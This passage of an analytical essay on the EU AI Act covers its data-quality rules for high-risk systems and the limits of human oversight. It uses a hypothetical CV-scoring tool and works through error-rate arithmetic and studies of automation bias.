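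Errors raise a similar problem, because nobody can count them without knowing the correct values. In practice, a provider would estimate the error rate by rechecking a random sample of records by hand. The recheck has to include the labels, because recital 67, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, extends the criteria to them.

The error rate is also less informative than the pattern of the errors. Suppose a program that reads scanned CVs gets 2% of dates wrong at random. The scorer's predictions become less precise, by about the same amount for everyone. If the program instead fails to recognise foreign diplomas, 2% of the records may again be wrong, but all of them understate the education of people who studied abroad, and the scorer will learn from that. Kretschmer and colleagues distinguish errors related to the outcome, which bias a model, from unrelated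 errors, which make it more variable. They think the second kind is critical for machines with tight tolerances, such as self-driving cars, and much less so where a system only makes recommendations to a person. Human review helps, however, only if the person notices the bad recommendations.

### Representative of whom, and with how many cases?

In statistics, a representative dataset has the same distribution as the population, with similar averages, spread and shares of each group. Article 10(3) adds that the data must have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The relevant population for the CV scorer is therefore the people who apply for the jobs, not the chain's current staff or the country's inhabitants.

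A dataset can match that population exactly and still reveal little about a small group. Suppose 0.5% of the chain's applicants have West African qualifications. A test set of 10,000 applications in the right proportions contains 50 of their applications. The scorer misjudges 5 of the 50, an error rate of 10%, compared with 5% for all other applicants. The scorer appears twice as likely to misjudge people with West African qualifications.

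Fifty cases are too few to tell. The usual 95% margin of error for an observed rate *p* in *n* cases is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 50, this gives about 8 percentage points, so the true error rate could plausibly be between 2% and 18%. (The formula is rough for so few cases; the more accurate Wilson interval is about 4% to 21%.) The scorer may be as accurate for these applicants as for anyone else, or it may make errors more than three times as often. With 1,000 cases and the same observed rate, the margin would shrink to about 2 points, and the company could be confident that the gap was real.

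The company would need 200,000 test applications to get 1,000 from this group at its natural share. Collecting extra cases from the group is much cheaper. The test data as a whole would then no longer mirror the applicants, but Article 10(3) lets a provider meet the criteria with a combination of datasets. The company could keep its proportional set to measure overall accuracy and add a second set for the small group. If it pooled the two, it would have to give the extra cases less weight before calculating an overall error rate.

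This remedy also fails for smaller subgroups. The 50 applicants may include only three women over 55, and the company may be unable to find a thousand more. Point (h) of Article 10(2) then applies, and the honest course is to record the gap and warn deployers in the instructions that the scorer's performance for this group is unknown.

The Act does not set a minimum number of cases or a maximum margin of error. The phrase "sufficiently representative" could support either requirement, but a provider that tests on population shares alone could reasonably argue that it complied.

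### Fit to place and use

Under Article 10(4), the data must take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. A CV-scoring system trained on German CVs may misread Irish ones, which follow other conventions. Applicants' behaviour also changes. Many now write their cover letters with a chatbot, so a fluent letter is less informative to an employer than it was in 2019. The system's function matters too, because one that is good at finding the best ten of 200 applicants may be bad at choosing which hundred to reject.

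The same paragraph also applies to critical infrastructure and border control. A grid monitor trained on data from a network in a mild climate may raise false alarms in a Finnish winter, and its training data will include few examples of the dangerous failures it is supposed to detect. Data for a border system can come from the right place and still contain wrong entries about individual travellers.

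Under Article 42, a system is presumed to comply with Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data that reflect the setting where it will be used. This is close to circular, because someone must still judge whether the data reflect that setting.

Suitable data also go out of date. Kretschmer and colleagues describe *concept drift*, in which changes in the world make a once-accurate dataset inaccurate, and they warn that people will adapt their behaviour to influence a model. Applicants who learn which words raise their score will use them. A provider can collect new data and retrain, but it pays the whole cost, while much of the harm from an outdated model falls on applicants, who are not its customers. Providers of tools from before December 2027 have a further reason not to retrain, because they risk losing the tools' exemption.

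### Testing for bias with sensitive data

To find out whether the scorer disadvantages an ethnic minority, the company has to know which applicants belong to it. The GDPR generally prohibits processing such information, and the same conflict arises for traits such as religion and disability. The *Article 4a* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the GDPR's special categories of data: race and ethnicity, political opinions, religion and philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify people. Sex and age are not on the list, so the company can compare men with women, or young with old, under the ordinary data protection rules.

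Removing the sensitive column from the data leaves the bias in place, because names, schools and postcodes carry much of the same information. Guessing ethnicity from names does not avoid the legal protections for sensitive data, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that they also cover data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly.

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special category data to detect and correct bias. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had objected that the same restriction in the draft left out providers of all other systems. The Digital Omnibus replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a.

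Article 4a permits the processing only exceptionally, to the extent strictly necessary, and on six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose.
2. Technical limits prevent re-use of the data, and state-of-the-art security protects them, including *pseudonymisation*, which replaces names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
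4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or once their retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The GDPR's other rules still apply. Providers of high-risk systems may rely on the article to meet their duties under Article 10(2)(f) and (g). The Omnibus extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, if the biases could affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Union justifies this in a recital on the grounds that deployers can also cause bias, and that bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk class, such as tools that score applications for public permits.

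The supermarket chain may therefore now test the scorer on its own applicants' ethnic data, but it does not have to, because the article states that the extension "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". Article 10(2), however, will require the software company to examine its data for bias from December 2027. It is unsettled whether this duty can require the company to process ethnic data. Article 4a says only that providers "may" do so, but a provider without such data will find it hard to show that it looked for ethnic bias.

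The permission already applies, so that providers can prepare for the later duty, but using it will not be simple. Read naturally, the fourth condition prevents the chain from sending its applicants' ethnic data to the software company, which has the model. It also prevents a specialist firm from collecting such data and selling them to providers, a gap that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had identified in the 2021 draft. Under the fifth condition, the company must delete the data after correcting a bias, so it may have to collect them again when it retrains the scorer. Applicants do not have to disclose their ethnicity. If those who distrust the employer decline, the test will include only the others, who may differ from them.

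### What people who work with the data report

The best evidence on whether companies are ready for these duties comes from a small interview study, *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026). For it, Wang, Groth and two colleagues interviewed fourteen practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten had technical roles in industries including banking, retail, transport and health, and four did legal and compliance work in auditing. Each interview lasted about an hour and included three hypothetical cases.

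In one case, a deployed model works well overall but significantly worse for a subgroup, such as older users. The participants said fixing this would often require new data or redesigned features, which were hard to justify against delivery deadlines. They also said they rarely had clear criteria for when a fairness fix was good enough. One engineer said that "it becomes a negotiation rather than a quality decision". Teams mostly checked fairness with improvised scripts, and none of the organisations had a unified set of tools for evaluating bias that would satisfy Article 10.

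Another case concerned a promising but incompletely documented dataset from an outside supplier. Several participants said they would not use it until someone had established how the supplier collected it and on what legal basis. Others admitted that they might try it under pressure. In the third case, a regulator asks for proof of data quality. Most teams could show some accuracy checks and tests, but many could not trace the data from collection to the finished model. One participant joked that reconstructing a dataset's history would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools".

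Some of the trouble arises because the lawyers and engineers meant different things by "accurate data". The lawyers meant correct records about individuals, as the GDPR requires, while the engineers meant sound statistical patterns in data they had already transformed. Each side could therefore believe it had dealt with accuracy. One participant said the legal and technical teams had each thought the other was in charge of the same procedures.

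Wang and Groth's study cannot show how common these problems are. They recruited mostly through professional contacts and at industry events, and their sample leans towards men and large companies. They relied on participants' accounts and had no access to internal systems. Only one participant worked with personnel data, on dashboards for a human resources department, and none built border systems. But the participants knew the GDPR well and were selected for their experience with regulated data, so companies without such staff are unlikely to be better prepared. The high-risk rules did not yet apply at the time, and a legal deadline may lead companies to give data work the budget that participants said it lacked.

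### The missing standards

Participants asked for templates, checklists and simple explanations of what regulators expect. Harmonised standards should supply some of this. JTC 21, the European standards bodies' joint committee on AI, is responsible for the subject, as slides by one of its working-group convenors show (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). Two drafts appear to address it. Judging by their working titles, prEN 18284 covers the quality and governance of datasets, and prEN 18283 covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. Neither was final in autumn 2026, so it is too early to say whether they will contain numbers, such as a minimum sample for each group, or only procedures.

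Providers can meanwhile use international standards, including the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 on bias, but these do not give a presumption of compliance. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) draw on such documents to turn the Act into concrete checks. Of their nine data governance checks, eight concern procedures and records, such as whether the provider tracks changes to its data. The only technical test is whether the provider encrypts its datasets. Under fairness, they add tests for gaps in representation and for differences between protected groups. None of these checks involves verifying a sample of labels. The list is explicitly not exhaustive, but it suggests how an assessment could pass a well-documented dataset with many wrong labels.

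### Products built on someone else's model

So far, the software company has trained its own model. Many vendors now build instead on a *general-purpose AI model*, which can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The vendor rents access to the model, writes instructions for scoring CVs, and perhaps trains it further on a few thousand examples. As the provider of the hiring tool, the vendor must meet Article 10, even though it has never seen the text used to train the original model.

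The Act does not make clear whether a vendor that builds a hiring tool on a language model must answer for the model's original training data. Article 10(1) applies to systems that use "techniques involving the training of AI models with data", which includes such a tool, whoever trained the model. On a strict reading, the original training data would have to meet the quality criteria for hiring. The vendor could never show that it does, and the model's developer probably could not either. As Kretschmer and colleagues observe, even a model trained on all the text on the internet is trained only on what people chose to make public. On a narrower reading, the vendor answers only for the data it uses itself to adapt the model and test the tool. This is more practical, but it means Article 10 does not cover the largest source of possible bias. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying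 Articles 8 to 15, which could settle the question.

Either way, the vendor has to meet the requirements mainly through the test data, which it controls. It can assemble applications like those its customers receive and include enough cases from small groups. But it cannot easily verify that the test is independent. If the model's developer collected the same CVs from the internet, the model may already have learned from them, which would make the result look better than it should. Recent applications that were never online are safer.

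Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully. The Digital Omnibus added AI models to the supplies covered and made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The duty starts in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

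Under separate rules that already apply, developers of general-purpose models must also give companies that build on these models some information about the type and origin of the training data. Neither duty entitles the vendor to inspect the data. What counts as "necessary information" is negotiable, but a start-up that rents a model from one of the largest AI companies will probably have to accept that company's standard terms.

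Article 25(2) covers organisations that become providers by changing somebody else's system, like the supermarket chain that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider must then cooperate closely with the new one. Under the Omnibus, this can include providing sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing and validation. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore exclude hiring from the permitted uses without having to cooperate with an employer that ignores the exclusion. That employer must meet all the duties in Article 10 without any right to information about the model's training data.

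## Can people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Good data reduce a system's errors but do not eliminate them, and Article 14 relies on human overseers to deal with the rest. An overseer reduces the total number of errors only if she corrects the system's mistakes more often than she overrules it when it is right.

Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to invite an applicant to an interview, and a share *e* of them are wrong. The reviewer catches a share *d* of the wrong outputs and mistakenly overrides a share *f* of the correct ones. The final error rate is

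*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*,

where the first term covers the errors she missed and the second the errors she introduced.

A reviewer who rarely overrides correct outputs can still make decisions less accurate. For example, if an AI system assesses 1,000 job applications and gets 5% of them wrong, it makes 50 errors. A recruiter who catches 40% of those errors and wrongly overrides 3% of the 950 correct outputs would remove 20 errors but add 28 or 29, raising the total to about 58.

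Rearranging the formula shows that review reduces errors only if *d*/*f* exceeds (1 − *e*)/*e*. At an error rate of 5% this threshold is 19, and the recruiter's ratio is about 13. The threshold rises steeply as the system improves:

| System's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases without review | Errors after this recruiter's review | *d*/*f* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 144 | 4 |
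| 10% | 100 | 87 | 9 |
| 5% | 50 | 58 | 19 |
| 1% | 10 | 36 | 99 |

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If an uncaught error did ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the threshold at 5% would fall from 19 to 1.9, and the recruiter's check would be well worth having. When there are more than two possible answers, *d* should include only the errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer, since a doctor may notice a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

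Testing whether oversight works therefore requires measuring both rates. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people who work with AI, also calls for this and notes that some experiments measure only whether people accept wrong advice.

### What experiments have found

Aviation researchers studied automation bias long before it became a legal term. People who work with automated aids make errors of *commission*, when they follow wrong advice, and errors of *omission*, when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. Much of the later evidence comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

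The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives enough figures to apply the formula. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

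So *d* was about 20% for the inexperienced readers and 46% for the very experienced ones, and *f* was about 20% and 18%. With *e* at 30%, the formula gives final error rates of about 38% and 29%. Copying every suggestion would have given an error rate of 30%, which is lower than the inexperienced readers' rate and only about one percentage point higher than the very experienced readers' rate. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because the AI product did not exist and the researchers chose its error rate.

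People trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. About 70% of the participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group of untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors somewhat without eliminating it.

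In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people who worked with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The same team's 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern, mostly with older kinds of AI and in almost entirely different experiments.

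Both results can hold in the same workplace. A recruiter with a CV scorer may choose better than a recruiter without one, but her review may not make the scores any more accurate. The averages don't show whether this is true for a particular employer, because results varied greatly between experiments, which included creative tasks as well as decisions.

People can also rely too little on AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review in which this was more common than relying on it too much. In the formula, relying too little appears as a high *f*, and warning reviewers to be sceptical could raise it further.

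These experiments used far more errors than a working system should make. In the later mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, as were half of the suggestions given to the misled doctors. At an error rate of 50%, the threshold for *d*/*f* is only 1, so a reviewer helps as long as she overrides wrong outputs more often than right ones. The same reviewer could worsen a system that is right 95% of the time. She may also catch a smaller share of errors at work than in the laboratory, because errors are rarer at work.

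### Why reviewers miss errors

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers and also list the preconditions for the overseer's task. To monitor a system, the overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there must be an intervention that is feasible in the time available.

A recruiter who sees a score and the CV behind it often has little else to check the score against. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. Some of the agent's programs appeared to work but contained defects. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that did not expose the defects, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

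People need to know the subject to interpret an AI system's output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted the errors. The workers caught 82% of simple slips, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. In one table, the figure was correct for a technical reason, but only 21% of the workers accepted it. Reviewers who understand the rules this poorly have both a low *d* and a high *f*.

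The awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for seems to offer limited protection. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites older research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

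Mistakes are harder to catch when they are rare. A recruiter who reviews forty scores an hour sees a wrong one every half hour on average if the system is 95% accurate, and every two and a half hours if it is 99% accurate. As Gaube and colleagues note, people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. They also lose skills that they no longer practise. The underlying problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, is that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to check the machine.

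The evidence on time pressure is mixed. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, the effect of time pressure on automation bias appears to depend on the task. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After controlling for other differences between participants, they found that slower participants caught more errors but also overrode more correct figures.

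Disagreeing with an AI system can also take extra work. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures, so it missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was about the same as the other group's. Typing a number takes little effort, but an employer may demand a written justification for each override, or set productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, which Gaube and colleagues identify as a threat to oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm a person's career.

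Making an AI system's outputs harder to override could reduce total errors if the system is nearly always right, because it would prevent more wrong overrides than correct ones. But it would do so by giving human reviewers less influence over decisions.

### Giving the reviewer better information

Many policies recommend that systems explain their outputs to the people who oversee them. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* summarises, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations whether they were right or wrong, so *d* and *f* in the formula both fell. Teams given explanations did no better than teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

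*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that also reviews the research on people, reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than solving the task alone. For example, a recruiter can look for a required licence if the CV scorer's explanation is that the applicant lacks one, but she has nothing to look up if the explanation is that the applicant has low "communication potential".

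Vaccaro and colleagues found that people's gains over working alone were larger when the AI's output came with an explanation. This is compatible with the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, because if the AI is usually better than the person, anything that leads her to accept more of its output will improve her results, even though she also accepts more of its mistakes. The Vaccaro finding is also only a correlation, since the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways from those without.

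A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer. The researchers built a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

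There is better evidence for showing users how uncertain a system is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI. Each doctor assessed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, and three of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

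This is a useful gain, though the interval also includes small gains. The doctors received both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped, and a single score does not separate the errors they caught from the correct advice they wrongly rejected. Each case rating was an average across three language models from different developers, so the light would be green if those models shared a mistake with ChatGPT.

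A reliable warning would also let an employer send the reviewer only the doubtful cases. Suppose the CV scorer flags 100 of its 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and these contain 30 of its 50 errors. Because 30% of the flagged outputs are wrong, the threshold for *d*/*f* drops to 2.3. If the recruiter reviews only these outputs, with the same *d* and *f* as before, she leaves 18 errors uncorrected and adds about 2. With the 20 unflagged errors, the total is 40, compared with 50 if nobody reviews anything and 58 if she reviews everything. But nobody checks the other 900 applications, including the 20 that the system scored wrongly.

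This may be the most practical way to limit the workload, since trials of a fixed caseload limit are hard to find. How much people have to review also depends on more than the system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To bring both up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one and 29.6% for the other.

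### Changing how people review

Several experiments have found that people rely less on an AI system's wrong advice if they must make their own decision before seeing it. This helps at the interpretation step, because reviewers can compare the output with their own judgement.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's feedback does not completely protect a person from its mistakes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants judged images before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students), so some people gave up correct answers they had already reached. The harm was much smaller than in the mammography experiment, but the tasks differed too much to attribute this to participants judging the images first.

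The larger obstacle is that a recruiter who assesses every CV before seeing its score does the work her employer bought the scorer to save. The employer could require this for only a random sample of applications, which would at least show how often her independent assessments differ from the scores.

Organisations could test reviewers on the job by planting errors in their work. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a version for scientific work in which the right answer is established independently, one known error is introduced, and the test records whether the reviewer locates it. In hiring, the employer could add applications to the ordinary caseload that have an agreed outcome but a deliberately wrong score, while making sure that the test harms no real applicant.

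Planting errors is the most direct way to measure *d*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, but it takes a fair number of cases. If a team of recruiters catches about 40% of planted errors, the employer needs to plant roughly 90 to measure that rate to within 10 percentage points. Measuring *f*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reject, takes more cases. If *f* is about 3%, measuring it to within one point takes around 1,100 outputs that somebody has independently confirmed to be correct. An employer that measures only *d* may reward its staff for rejecting everything.

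It is uncertain whether planted errors also keep people alert. *Known Good, Known Bad* sets out a procedure but does not test it on human overseers. Beck and colleagues ran a study that came close to a test. The first three figures were all wrong for half of their participants and all right for the others, which made no difference to how well people checked the next seven. But three cases are few, and participants who missed the errors had no reason to grow suspicious.

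Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a small bonus of £0.75 for scoring in the top 10% for accuracy, but this had no meaningful effect either. Attitudes mattered more. People sceptical of AI and automation missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also overrode more correct figures. An employer could consider this when choosing overseers, but more than half of the scored figures in this task were wrong, which favours sceptics.

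### Second reviewers and override rates

Adding a second reviewer can help or harm, depending on how the two opinions are combined. Suppose two recruiters each catch 40% of the scorer's errors (*d*) and wrongly override 3% of its correct outputs (*f*), and they err independently. If either can override the scorer alone, together they catch 64% of its errors but wrongly override 5.9% of its correct outputs, and the total for 1,000 applications rises to about 74 errors. If both must agree to override, they catch only 16% of the errors but wrongly override fewer than one correct output in a thousand, and the total falls to about 43.

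The assumption of independence is optimistic, because both recruiters see the same score and it can mislead them both. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who have seen the same AI suggestion can make their work look more accurate than it is. Each recruiter may also check less carefully because the other is there. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring case with two designated overseers, found that responsibility could become diffuse, and called for clearer roles. They did not test the finding with real reviewers.

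The easiest measure is how often reviewers override the system. If they never do so over thousands of cases, that is a strong sign that nobody is checking, unless the system is perfect. But a plausible override rate is little evidence that reviewers are catching errors. The recruiter in the first example overrides 48 or 49 of 1,000 outputs, and only 20 of those are real errors. A colleague who caught 97% of the errors and never overrode a correct output would have the same override rate, but would miss one or two errors instead of 58.

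*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends considering correction rates together with reviews of individual cases, reviewers' reasons and the time they spent. Setting a minimum override rate for a good system would do harm, because reviewers would have to reject correct outputs to reach it.

Override rates are more informative when tracked over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of Kentucky judges who changed their decisions when the state introduced a risk-scoring tool, then drifted back towards their old habits. A trial in the first month would have misrepresented how the judges made decisions in the second year.

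### The case against oversight mandates

Green, a University of Michigan scholar, draws a harsher conclusion from this kind of evidence. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and the rules for two controversial kinds of risk-scoring tool in the United States. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven, including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, called for human involvement to be "meaningful" in some sense.

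His first objection is that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. In the United States, judges often overrode risk scores that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Green also argues that the promise of oversight leads people to accept flawed tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about a risk-scoring program called COMPAS but allowed judges to consult it in sentencing, as long as they exercised discretion. Green replies that if the court did not trust the program without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence for trusting the program with that oversight. An agency that expects its staff to override a tool frequently should improve the tool or stop using it. Green thinks that if the use of a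 tool is itself unjust, excellent oversight would only make that use harder to oppose.

Green proposes *institutional oversight* in two stages, rather than removing people and letting the software decide. In the first stage, a public agency that wants to adopt an algorithm would have to justify in writing that the algorithm is trustworthy and that the decision suits an algorithm at all, which is less likely the more individual discretion the decision requires. The agency would also need evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm and that they make better decisions with it. Researchers would test this in experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring after adoption. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could refuse approval, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, decides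 whether city departments may use surveillance technology.

Vaccaro and colleagues later found a similar shortfall with generative AI, which supports the first objection. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test. Green shows that courts, agencies and vendors cite human discretion when they defend their tools, but he doesn't show that they would have given up the tools without that argument. His proposal could also be slow and expensive, particularly for a small agency, although a tool used to decide who goes to prison probably justifies the expense.

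### Who takes the blame

If oversight fails, the overseer is the easiest person to hold responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. She found that responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. Her term compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the extract that EPIC reproduces, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* cites the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France aircraft and the safety driver of an Uber test car as examples.

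Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers for an improper investigation, and so did the police chief, who said that the technology had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The officers had investigated badly, but the department's leaders had chosen a system that the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time.

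A recruiter has no oversight duties under the AI Act, but her employer can blame her for a discriminatory rejection she approved after thirty seconds. Her best defence would be a record of how many cases she had to clear that day and whether her manager had ever accepted an override, so keeping such records makes it harder for her employer to scapegoat her.

### What can be said for human review

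People often have information that the system lacks. Green cites an exception to his own pessimism in which De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of its errors. A recruiter who phones an applicant about a gap in her CV is in a similar position. New information can raise *d* without raising *f*, which is hard to achieve by telling a reviewer to be more careful or sceptical. This is a reason to give overseers the time and means to find things out, rather than just a screen with a score and two buttons.

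Another defence is that a person who answers for a decision can hear an appeal. The error formula does not include the value of being able to put one's case to somebody who can change the result. Appeals also make human review more worthwhile under the formula, because people are more likely to complain about wrong decisions than right ones and may bring evidence that the system never had. If 20% of the contested decisions are wrong, the threshold for *d*/*f* is 4 instead of 19.

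Green objects that a right to appeal burdens people after the harm has happened, and that many lack the knowledge or means to use it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that people may file few complaints only because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences, and that an organisation should check whether a different person really re-examines the case. Appeals are therefore useful alongside checks made before a decision takes effect, but are a poor substitute for them.

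Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that Green's criticism concerns weaker rules, since the text of Article 14 requires oversight to be *effective*. But it is difficult to prove that oversight is effective. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a capability, while outsiders can observe only that the deployer assigned someone and trained them. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the trial in Pakistan supports the point. Every doctor in it had completed the training, and an inspector who checked the certificates would have found nothing wrong.

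The provider could produce better evidence in its Article 9 tests by having trained recruiters work at the error rate its customers will encounter, and by reporting both *d* and *f*. That would satisfy much of the first stage of Green's proposal. But the provider chooses what to measure, and it has little reason to disclose the result if its reviewers fail to break even.

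## Do recruiters correct biased hiring recommendations?

A recruiter can correct a biased recommendation only if she sees the application of the person it harms. Often she does not, because the software has already chosen which applications reach her. Suppose the supermarket chain uses AI at every stage of hiring, from the job description to the interview.

### Where a person looks

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a program that writes job descriptions can be exempt from the high-risk rules if the recruiter sets the tasks and qualifications herself and the program only turns them into text, because that is a narrow procedural task. The program is not exempt if it works out the required qualifications from a rough outline of the job, because those requirements affect who can succeed. The recruiter reads the description in either case, but an unnecessary requirement that excludes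 many women may look ordinary to her.

When a vacancy is advertised on social media, an advertising system picks which users see it. The recruiter sees who applied, but not who was never shown the advert. Targeted job advertising is high-risk, but the draft excludes adverts placed only according to a website's content, since anyone who visits the site can see them.

The chain may also use a sourcing tool, which searches professional networks and CV databases for people who meet the recruiter's criteria. She sees only the people on the list it returns. The tool is also high-risk under the draft, even though she chose the criteria.

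The CV scorer ranks the applications, and the recruiter reads those at the top. In one example, the draft classifies a ranking tool as high-risk even though recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations, because the scores are still a primary input to the decision. Another example is a background-check program that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. The Commission notes that an employer with many applicants may exclude the "high risk" ones before anyone opens their files, even if human review is formally part of the process.

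A person usually meets the applicant at the interview, though some employers first use software to score written or recorded answers and rank applicants to decide whom to invite. By the interview, most of the people a biased system could have harmed are no longer being considered.

### The applicants below the shortlist

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 of them are suitable. The scorer shortlists 100 people, of whom 60 are suitable. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist and never makes a mistake will remove the 40 unsuitable people (the wrong acceptances in the error formula), but she will not find any of the 140 suitable people the scorer rejected (the wrong rejections). If the shortlist contains 80 men and 20 women because the scorer marks women down, she can make it more balanced only by removing men.

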